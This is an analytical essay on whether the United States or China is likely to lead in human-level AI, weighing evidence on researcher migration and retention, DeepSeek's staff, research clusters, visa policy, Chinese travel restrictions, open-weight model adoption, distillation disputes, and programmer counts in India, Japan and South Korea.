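Most of the evidence about where top researchers come from and where they work starts with the NeurIPS conference. The think tank MacroPolo sampled 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to nationality. By that measure, 29% were of Chinese origin and 20% American, but American institutions employed 59% of the sample and Chinese institutions 11%. Two-thirds of the top-tier researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in other countries. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) concluded that the United States had built its lead by importing people.

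MacroPolo repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the Chinese-origin share had jumped to 47%, though the United States was still the leading place to work for roughly the top 2% of researchers. American institutions now employed 42% of the sample and Chinese ones 28%, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment.

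The United States did not lose researchers in absolute terms, because the conference nearly doubled in size, from 1,428 papers to 2,671. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the American total grew by about a third in three years, while the Chinese total grew nearly fivefold.

Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2022 study reports more Chinese researchers staying at home but gives no figure. As a rough estimate, if nearly everyone at a Chinese institution is of Chinese origin, dividing 28% by 47% suggests that about 60% of Chinese-origin researchers worked for Chinese institutions in 2022. The same calculation gives 38% for 2019, very close to the 37% in the actual data, so the method seems reasonable. On this estimate, the third step of the argument, that more of China's researchers now stay, is correct.

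In its 2020 study, MacroPolo considered what would happen if the United States expelled every Chinese-origin researcher and all of them returned to China. American institutions would lose 29% of their top-tier researchers, which would reduce their share of the world total from 59% to about 42% and raise China's to about 28%. MacroPolo found those same shares in 2022, without any expulsion. China's share had risen mostly because it produced new researchers and kept them.

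By 2025 China had overtaken the United States as the largest contributor to NeurIPS. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) analysed all papers accepted in 2024 and 2025, and found that China's contribution was also growing faster than any other region's. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authorships from China, 9,058 from the United States and 1,120 from South Korea, which came third. Tsinghua University and Peking University each had more authorships than Google, the leading American institution.

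These newer figures count authorships, so a researcher with ten papers appears ten times, and they can't extend MacroPolo's series, which counted individual people. They also weight every accepted paper equally. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) separates out the papers chosen for talks at ICLR, another leading AI conference, where reviewers select about 4% of papers. Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of the affiliations on ordinary papers but 30% on the selected ones, while American institutions accounted for about 30% and 40%. AI World reports a similar pattern at NeurIPS 2025.

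| Conference | What the researchers counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | Country of first degree | 29% | 20% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Employer or university | 11% | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Employer or university | 28% | 42% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Authorships | 12,046 | 9,058 |
| ICLR 2026, ordinary papers | Affiliations | about 40% | about 30% |
| ICLR 2026, papers selected for talks | Affiliations | about 30% | about 40% |

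The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes another count, in which about 32% of the papers at a leading AI conference came from the United States and 7.7% from Hong Kong. Social media users pointed out that mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half. The headline comes from a joke by a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, who also counted Singapore and the many Chinese-American researchers in the United States. Those researchers work for American companies, so they belong on the American side when predicting which country will build human-level AI first.

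All these counts probably overstate China's strength somewhat. American frontier developers have become secretive about their best work, and researchers who no longer publish are not counted. Someone who has spent three years on an unpublished training method at OpenAI may be among the most valuable researchers in the world and have no recent NeurIPS paper. DeepSeek, by contrast, has published detailed papers on its main models.

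### Who stays and who returns

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample to see whether the United States was losing the Chinese researchers it already had. Of the 675 researchers in the sample, 100 were of Chinese origin and at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

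MacroPolo had found in 2020 that 88% of top-tier Chinese researchers who finished graduate school in the United States stayed on to work, and the rate hardly changed. This is striking because, in between, some American politicians proposed banning Chinese students altogether, visa renewals ran late, and prosecutors brought spying cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese university researchers said they felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

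The sample is small, however, and everyone in it was already publishing at the top level in 2019. Many had jobs, homes and families in America before relations got worse. Younger researchers may choose differently. One doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around him stay and 30% go back to China, though that is one person's impression. Chinese companies are trying to attract such people, and Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had recruiting booths at NeurIPS.

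The few who leave can also have a disproportionate effect. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. If a few people with rare know-how can start a competitive laboratory, an 87% stay rate gives less protection than it seems to.

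### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek is the favourite example of people who think talent decides the outcome. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the 223 people listed on DeepSeek's first five major papers, and found career records for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some tie to an American institution, but most of those had spent just a year there.

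In June 2026 the Hoover Institution updated its study of DeepSeek's researchers to cover seven papers and 356 authors. The proportion who had spent their whole careers in China had barely changed, at 145 of the 271 whose careers Hoover could trace. But only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers belonged to this group, so the core staff seem to have had more experience abroad than the rest. Brookings therefore exaggerates when it says that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's model.

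Some of the career records may be wrong, because a catalogue like OpenAlex can easily merge two people who share a name, especially when the names are Chinese and written in Latin letters. The 2025 study places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at the drug company Otsuka. It also includes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although published accounts put his education and career in China. Errors like these give people foreign affiliations they never had, so the home-grown share is probably higher than 54%.

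Zegart and Johnston also compared the team's publishing record with that of the people behind OpenAI's o1. The OpenAI team averaged 4,403 citations each and DeepSeek's just over 1,000. The medians were much closer, at 338 and 249, so a few very famous researchers account for most of OpenAI's higher average. This fits Lee's picture rather well, since DeepSeek had fewer stars but about as many solid researchers. Citations are a crude measure of skill, though. DeepSeek's median rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because other researchers were citing its own successful papers.

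The Hoover researchers found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, which seems to contradict Carnegie's findings. They take this as evidence that America trains people who then leave. But a sample drawn from DeepSeek's papers excludes Chinese researchers who stayed at Google, and most of the people in it are bound to have gone home or never left. The figures show that returnees are important to DeepSeek. Carnegie's method is much better for measuring the share of American-trained researchers who go home, because it starts with people who were in the United States and follows them from there.

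### Why it helps to be in the same place

Besides the number of researchers, how close they are to one another may also matter. Much of what a good AI researcher knows never gets into a paper, such as which promising ideas failed and how to tell early whether a training run is going wrong. People pick this up from colleagues and take it with them when they change jobs.

Changing jobs is unusually easy in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several leading developers are within commuting distance of one another. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor, while Chinese law allows them for up to two years. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to senior staff at rival companies. OpenAI's research chief told colleagues that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home", according to a column on Magzter. Eight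 of the first 12 recruits to Meta's new laboratory had graduated from universities in mainland China.

The economist Enrico Moretti measured the benefit of such clusters in a study of American inventors published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021. The ten largest clusters in computer science contained 69% of the country's inventors in that field. Moretti followed individual inventors over time and found that when they moved to a city with a larger cluster in their own field, they produced more and better patents.

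Inventors might simply move to clusters when their careers are taking off, so Moretti also looked at Rochester, New York, where the decline of the film company Kodak shrank the local cluster for reasons unrelated to the city's other inventors. Those inventors' output fell compared with that of similar inventors elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the cluster itself was helping them. Patents are only a loose guide to progress in AI, however, and frontier developers keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them.

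Leading AI research is at least as concentrated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States and found that 62% were at ten universities and companies.

China has clusters comparable to those in the United States, so clusters don't give the United States an advantage. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, name Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three places that increasingly shape AI research. The Bay Area probably still has more people who have worked on the largest training runs, because companies there have had the chips to do them. If so, its advantage in know-how comes partly from its advantage in compute, since engineers in China can hardly learn to keep 100,000 chips working together without access to that many.

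### Can the United States keep importing talent?

The main reply to the case for China is that the United States does not need to train the most people, because it can hire people trained in other countries, including China. CSET's figures support this. Of its 217 leading researchers, 70% were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China, and 87% of the foreign group were still at American institutions in September 2022.

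Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. If that is right, the United States has nearly lost the advantage that the reply depends on.

However, the index's section on mobility gives only net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so some of the drop may come from more people leaving. Net flow is also still positive, though it fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both 12-month averages. If these are monthly figures, the United States was gaining nearly 4,000 people a year at the peak and is now gaining about 300. It already has 220,520 AI authors and inventors by the same count, more than four times as many as India, the second-highest of the countries covered.

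Those countries do not include China. The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks talent outside China, so they may miss many of the researchers who would once have gone from Beijing to Stanford and now stay at home, the group that matters most here. The best evidence on them is still the NeurIPS figures for 2019 and 2022, which point in the same direction as the index.

American policy has not helped the country attract skilled foreigners. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but by August President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 of them. In September 2025 he announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Officials later said that students already in the country could move to an H-1B without paying the fee. This exempts the most common route,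 since most foreign researchers at American institutions first came for graduate school. The fee is also negligible for a company that offers $100 million bonuses, but it might matter to a university or a small start-up.

The United States has the most to lose in graduate school. Brookings reports that temporary visa holders earned 59% of US doctorates in computer science in 2021. It lists visa problems and suspicion of Chinese researchers among the reasons American universities now attract fewer of them. MacroPolo estimated from its 2019 sample that if the United States withdrew the visas of Chinese students alone, it would lose 32% of its top-tier AI students, and the number in China would more than triple.

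The talent argument is much stronger if human-level AI takes a long time to arrive. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish in about 2031. If human-level AI arrives before then, the people who build it will mostly be those who are already working, and the United States has kept nearly all of its current researchers. If it takes until 2040, the students who are now choosing Tsinghua over Stanford will be in mid-career, and the fall in migration could put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

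### Beijing's limits on travel

China has begun using compulsion as well as attraction to keep its researchers. Earlier in 2026 it started requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad. In September it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some of them, even for short trips. This account comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, as summarized by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). There is no general travel ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of all the restricted staff. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

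Under border regulations that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. In April the government also blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders and a base in Singapore.

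These measures should reduce the number of senior people who leave, but they may also discourage others from returning. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether he could still visit his old colleagues and whether his children could travel. Several of the people who built China's leading AI companies are returnees, so China could lose more by deterring the next few than it gains from the restrictions. The restrictions also bring back the isolation that Goertzel listed in 2009 as one of China's weaknesses.

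The measures are some evidence that Beijing fears losing its best people, since a government confident of keeping them would have little reason to check their families' holiday plans. But Beijing may be worried mainly about protecting secrets rather than preventing emigration.

### More papers but fewer leading models

If skilled people alone decided the outcome, China's recent gains should have shown up in its models by now. They have shown up in its research. Stanford HAI finds that China leads in AI publications and citations, and that it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, while China produced 30.

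One explanation is that people who published their first papers in 2022 may only now be leading projects. Another is that China's researchers don't have enough chips to try out their ideas. The second explanation gives considerable support to the compute view, since it implies that adding researchers helps little where chips are the bottleneck.

The argument also conflates the claim that skilled people will decide which country is first with the claim that the country will be China. Skilled people might well decide it, but the United States could still be first, because so many of the best ones, including a large number from China, work there. For talent to give China the lead, its own pool would have to become better than the mixed one in California before anyone reaches human-level AI. The figures on students and migration make that plausible for the late 2030s, but the 87 researchers out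 of 100 who stayed are strong evidence against it happening in the next few years.

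## The case that no country will be clearly first

Some people expect no country to be clearly first, for largely unrelated reasons. One is that knowledge about AI crosses borders too fast for any country to stay far ahead. Another is that rivals will develop different abilities in a different order, so each can claim to have been first at something. People also argue that China is mostly pursuing goals other than building human-level AI first, but in that case the United States should be clearly first.

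### How methods spread

Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Washington advisory firm McLarty Associates, thinks American companies will struggle to hold a lasting lead just by keeping their models closed, because Chinese developers release capable models while still catching up. Combs (2026) reported his comments in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*, days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

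Publication is the most open way for techniques to spread, since Chinese and American developers can read the same papers. DeepSeek published a technique called sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts, and its Chinese rival Z.ai adopted it, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

Developers can also rebuild methods that nobody has fully published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information to go on. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24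 calculations to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch's admittedly speculative figure for o1. Just knowing that a method works helps rivals decide where to put their effort.

### Yang Zhilin

People carry knowledge that never gets into papers. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, is the best-known recent example. He entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011, where he studied computer science and joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Z.ai. He then did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His supervisors there were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who was running AI research at Apple, and William Cohen, who was a principal scientist at Google. He also interned at Meta and Google. Most of these details come from an AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026), but an NVIDIA fellowship page confirms his Tsinghua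 degree, his supervisors and his time at Meta's laboratory, then called Facebook AI Research.

In Pittsburgh, Yang helped develop Transformer-XL, a method that lets a language model draw on much longer text. Four years later, the main selling point of Moonshot's first chatbot was its ability to handle long texts. It could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at a time and, within months, 2 million. Yang seems to have taken his research interests home, although the Transformer-XL paper was already public by then.

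When Yang finished his doctorate in 2019, Apple tried to hire him. Some Americans later blamed immigration policy for his departure, but Salakhutdinov said Yang "was quite determined to go back and build a start-up" and would have regretted it for the rest of his life if he hadn't tried. Salakhutdinov added that many of his foreign students stay, and that the immigration process can intimidate even the best of them.

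After Yang returned to China, his first company worked with Huawei on a large language model, and he took part in Wu Dao, a project of the Beijing Academy of AI. He had therefore brought his American training to a start-up, a chipmaker and a research institute before he founded Moonshot with two friends from Tsinghua in early 2023.

Yang's career supports the view that knowledge crosses borders, but it also shows that people can take years to bring it with them. Seven years passed between his doctorate and Kimi K3. A returning researcher also needs colleagues, money and chips, and Yang found his co-founders at home.

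### Chinese models in American products

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, adapt and run. Most leading Chinese developers release their models this way, while OpenAI and Google offer some open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed (Scientific American). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. In July, the five models with the highest weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese open-weight models (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). This ranking exaggerates their popularity, since most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

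Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how American companies use these models. Their report, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), concludes that both start-ups and large companies are adopting them because they are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems. The chairmen consider this a threat and compare it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment a decade earlier.

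IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that the lawmakers examined. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them would take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

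Answering Airbnb's guests has little to do with building human-level AI. The third company, Anysphere, is more relevant because it makes AI models itself. It built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot, which became public only when an independent developer recognised it. Another American start-up, Thinking Machines, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its first model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

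OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' answers, but the terms of Moonshot, a Beijing company, allow it. The investment firm Sequoia points out that if Moonshot did learn from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then developers in California can now legally download a Chinese model that contains some American know-how. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in both directions.

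Either government could restrict this route. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Stanford researchers warn that "it is by no means guaranteed" that Beijing will keep supporting open-weight models (The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*).

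### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can be much faster. The word originally meant only training a student model to learn the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of those probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the answers alone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

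In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Researchers also complained that US officials had offered no evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3. Five weeks is very little time to build a model of K3's size from nothing, but it could be enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the final stages of training. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling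 models*.

It is harder to establish how much distillation helps than whether it happens. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so this is enough to improve a model noticeably. But he doubts that it was crucial, because answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make the student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem.

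Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Chan says that distillation doesn't fully explain the progress, and Beren (2026) expects that ending distillation would do little harm to Chinese developers (*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and mildest for large ones with plenty of their own data. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now also use open-weight models as teachers, so cutting off Claude and GPT would not end the practice.

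### Why copying falls short of overtaking

Epoch AI considered three ways for a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the rival's methods, and training on the answers of the rival's models. Only invention gives the smaller developer a real chance of overtaking. Copying takes time, because even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own. If that takes three months, the rival has three more months to move ahead.

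Epoch guesses that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can reduce the compute a developer needs several times over. That would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Reinforcement learning is hard to copy because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

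A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic owned both models, so it could choose the data and repeat the process freely. Moonshot would need its own improvements to surpass Claude, although catching up cheaply might leave it with more money and chips to develop them.

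Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its capability index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days after K2.6 and scored 158.2. The uncertainty ranges for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the average over several models is more reliable than any one comparison.

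These figures cover only released models, so the real lag may be longer. The House chairmen's report cites an American developer who said in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude from this that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind. But five months is only slightly less than six, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it.

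Keeping models unreleased also makes them harder to copy, because distillation (training a model on another model's answers) requires access to the original. If American companies become more secretive as they approach human-level AI, China will get the least help from distillation at the stage when it would matter most. Some of the knowledge would still spread through papers and departing employees, but more slowly.

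### First at different things

The second argument is that AI's abilities are uneven. If a Chinese model is the first to run a factory and an American model is the first to do original research, both countries will have a claim to being first. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) credits the United States with a lead in software and large agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own, and China with a lead in physical AI such as robots.

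Distillation could make such splits more common, because narrow skills are much easier to copy than general ability. In the DeepSeek experiments, training on R1's answers cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold for a test of graduate-level science, but more than a hundredfold for one mathematics test. A follower could therefore match the leader in a few chosen subjects while staying far behind in the rest.

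On the other hand, leads in single abilities may not last. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the abilities where they lag. To find out why, its authors predicted the score of a developer's new model in each ability from two earlier scores:

new score = constant + ρ × (own old score) + δ × (best rival's score)

They also adjusted for the developer, the ability and the quarter of the year. If developers were responding to strong rivals, or learning from them, δ should be positive, but they found no evidence that it was. Catching up was associated with a developer's own weakness rather than a rival's strength, perhaps because the first improvements in any ability are the easiest. Some of it may also be chance, since the successor to a model that scored unluckily low in one subject will probably do better.

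This is also a problem for the knowledge-spreading argument. Followers may catch up mainly because early progress is easy, in which case they would have caught up even with much less copying.

China's best chance of a separate first is in robotics, but its lead there is mostly in manufacturing. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan rates Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars, and Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind as the developers of the best AI models for robots. Robot skills such as folding laundry also would not count towards human-level AI.

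Chan found American models ahead across intellectual work, from mathematics and reasoning to programming and long tasks. Different developers lead in different abilities, but for now most of those leaders are American. The case that no country will be clearly first would be stronger if a Chinese developer led in one of the abilities that matter most, such as AI research or ordinary paid office work.

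### Is China trying to be first?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in a 2025 article for The Wire China that China was not racing to build human-level AI. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that it was close and thought current methods probably couldn't produce it. China's leaders had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Official plans concentrated on getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. In their view, the race was between American companies, which used the threat of China to argue against regulation.

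Chan reached a similar conclusion in 2026. He described China as running several other races: to make models efficient, to get people to use them, and to put AI into machines. Robotics is a major priority in China's latest five-year plan and a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Open-weight models help adoption because they are free to download.

Chinese companies may have adopted this strategy partly out of necessity, since they spend much less on AI. A company that can't afford the largest training runs has good reason to stress low cost, whatever it would prefer. It is also unclear whether the strategy is working. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict one another, so China may not be ahead in using AI.

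Several of the most important Chinese developers say they want to build human-level AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. State-backed efforts, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, are also pursuing AGI. Even if a government puts factories first, its companies and institutes can still work on human-level AI, and a single developer could build the first system.

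Ambitions can also change quickly. In 2024 Moonshot was spending heavily to attract users. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Moonshot cut its advertising, dropped the model it was developing and put its resources into a more capable one, Kimi K2, which it released that July. Beijing can change course too. DeepSeek apparently received little direct state support before its breakthrough, but afterwards the premier invited its founder to a government symposium. American restrictions on chips had already pushed China into what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make its own. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest five-year plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in AGI.

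A government can redirect money and political attention within months, but it can't expand its supply of chips and electricity that quickly. If China's government decided in 2027 to try to be first, it would have to start with the chips the country already had. A late change of mind would therefore help China much more if human-level AI is ten years away than if it is two.

### No clear first, or a close second

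Outsiders may struggle to tell a tie from a narrow defeat, because release dates show which model existed first only if they are far enough apart. Suppose each country's developer keeps its model private for one to four months before releasing it. If the American model came out in March and the Chinese one in May, either could have existed first. If the Chinese one came out in July instead, the American model must have been first. The gap between releases has to be longer than the difference between the longest and shortest plausible delays, which is three months in this example. The four-month average for open-weight models is only slightly longer than that.

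Outside testers with access to unreleased models in both countries could establish the order more directly by recording when each model first passed the same tests. If one country's models passed first on tests of paid work, AI research and general ability, that country would be clearly first, even if the other followed soon after. If the order differed between tests, no country would be clearly first.

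A Chinese model that matched an American one after months of public access would be weak evidence of a tie, because its developer could have learned from the American model's answers. The evidence would be much stronger if a Chinese model reached an important ability before any American model had shown it in public. Kimi K3 did not clearly do this. Many analysts said that it rivalled or even surpassed the American models, but Soliman, who was impressed by it, called it "close enough" rather than better, and said it often used more compute to reach that level.

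## Whether many programmers make a leading AI country: India and Japan

A large supply of engineers is probably not enough to produce frontier AI. India has no frontier model, although it has more programmers than any country except the United States and perhaps China, and they have spent decades writing software for the world's largest companies. Japan, by contrast, is short of programmers, but it is rich and makes materials that advanced chip factories depend on. It tried to lead the world in AI in the 1980s and failed.

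### Counting programmers

Most national counts of programmers come from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026) reports that India had 27 million developers on the site in April 2026, more than two million of whom had joined since January. The American figure is from 2025, when the United States had 28 million developers and India had 21.9 million, according to Particle.news' *GitHub Octoverse 2025*, which adds that GitHub expects India to be ahead by 2030. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* ranks China third and Japan sixth in 2025.

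Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a student doing a first exercise counts the same as an engineer who keeps a bank's systems running. The count also leaves out many Chinese programmers, who can't always reach the site and often use Chinese alternatives such as Gitee.

Counting commits, which are saved changes to a program, gives a better idea of how much work people do. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 1.06 billion for the United States, 446 million for India, 158 million for Japan and 139 million for South Korea. That is about 38 commits per American developer and 20 per Indian developer. But India is catching up, with its share of the world total rising from 3.9% in 2019 to 9.4% in 2025.

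But commit counts don't measure how hard the work was, and these figures cover only public projects. They will also become less useful as a measure of human work. In September 2026, AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the changes that GitHub users proposed to one another's code, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

### Testing them

In *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (2019), Prashant Loyalka of Stanford University and his colleagues measured skill directly with a two-hour exam in programming, algorithms and software engineering. They tested nationally representative samples of final-year computer science students: 678 in China, 364 in India, 551 in Russia and 6,847 in the United States, according to Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers*.

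The American students scored 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations higher than those in China, India and Russia, so the average American did better than about 80% of the students in each of those countries. The gap was about as large between elite universities, and students at elite Chinese, Indian and Russian universities scored about as well as those at ordinary American ones. The American lead remained when the comparison included only the 89% of the American sample who said English alone was their best language, so foreign students do not explain it.

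A gap of this size matters most among the top students. Suppose scores in both countries follow bell curves of the same width, with India's centred 0.8 standard deviations lower. A score two standard deviations above the American average would put a student in the top 2.3% in the United States and the top 0.26% in India. India would need about nine times as many graduates as the United States to have the same number at that level. The real ratio may be smaller, because India's few elite universities are much better than the rest, which probably makes its scores more spread out.

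Chinese and Indian students did about equally well on the exam, so it does not explain why China is so far ahead of India in AI. The people who took it are now around 30, old enough to be working at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Loyalka, Liu and colleagues later followed tens of thousands of computer science and electrical engineering students in the same four countries, and found that Indian students gained academic skills in their first two years of university while Chinese students did not. China's lead must therefore have come from something other than better teaching of the average programmer.

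Programming contest results reflect the skill of the best students, but they predict AI leadership no better than the number of programmers does. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students solve algorithm problems against the clock. Russian universities won nine world finals in a row from 2012, yet Russia does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of the countries that produced notable AI models in 2025. Sanctions and emigration partly explain its absence, but Russia was not a leading AI country before 2022 either.

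### Few researchers, several models

AI authors and inventors are closer than programmers in general to the people who build models. Stanford HAI counts 50,460 of them in India, 6,280 in Japan and 5,960 in South Korea, and leaves out China. To be counted, a person needs some visible AI work, such as a paper or a model, which is easier than publishing at NeurIPS. Only 18.5% of those in India have doctorates, compared with 42.5% in South Korea, but India still has more people with doctorates, about 9,300 compared with about 2,500.

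South Korea nevertheless produced five notable models in 2025, the third most of any country, while neither India nor Japan appears in the chart. Epoch AI chooses the notable models based on technical advances, historical importance or many citations.

| | United States | India | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub commits, 2025 | 1.06 billion | 446 million | 158 million | 139 million |
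| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | 50,460 | 6,280 | 5,960 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 15,920 | 530 | about 5,300 | about 7,400 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | not in chart | not in chart | 5 |

The patent totals for Japan and South Korea are Stanford HAI's per-person rates multiplied by population. Patent law differs between countries, but not enough to explain the tenfold gap between Japan and India.

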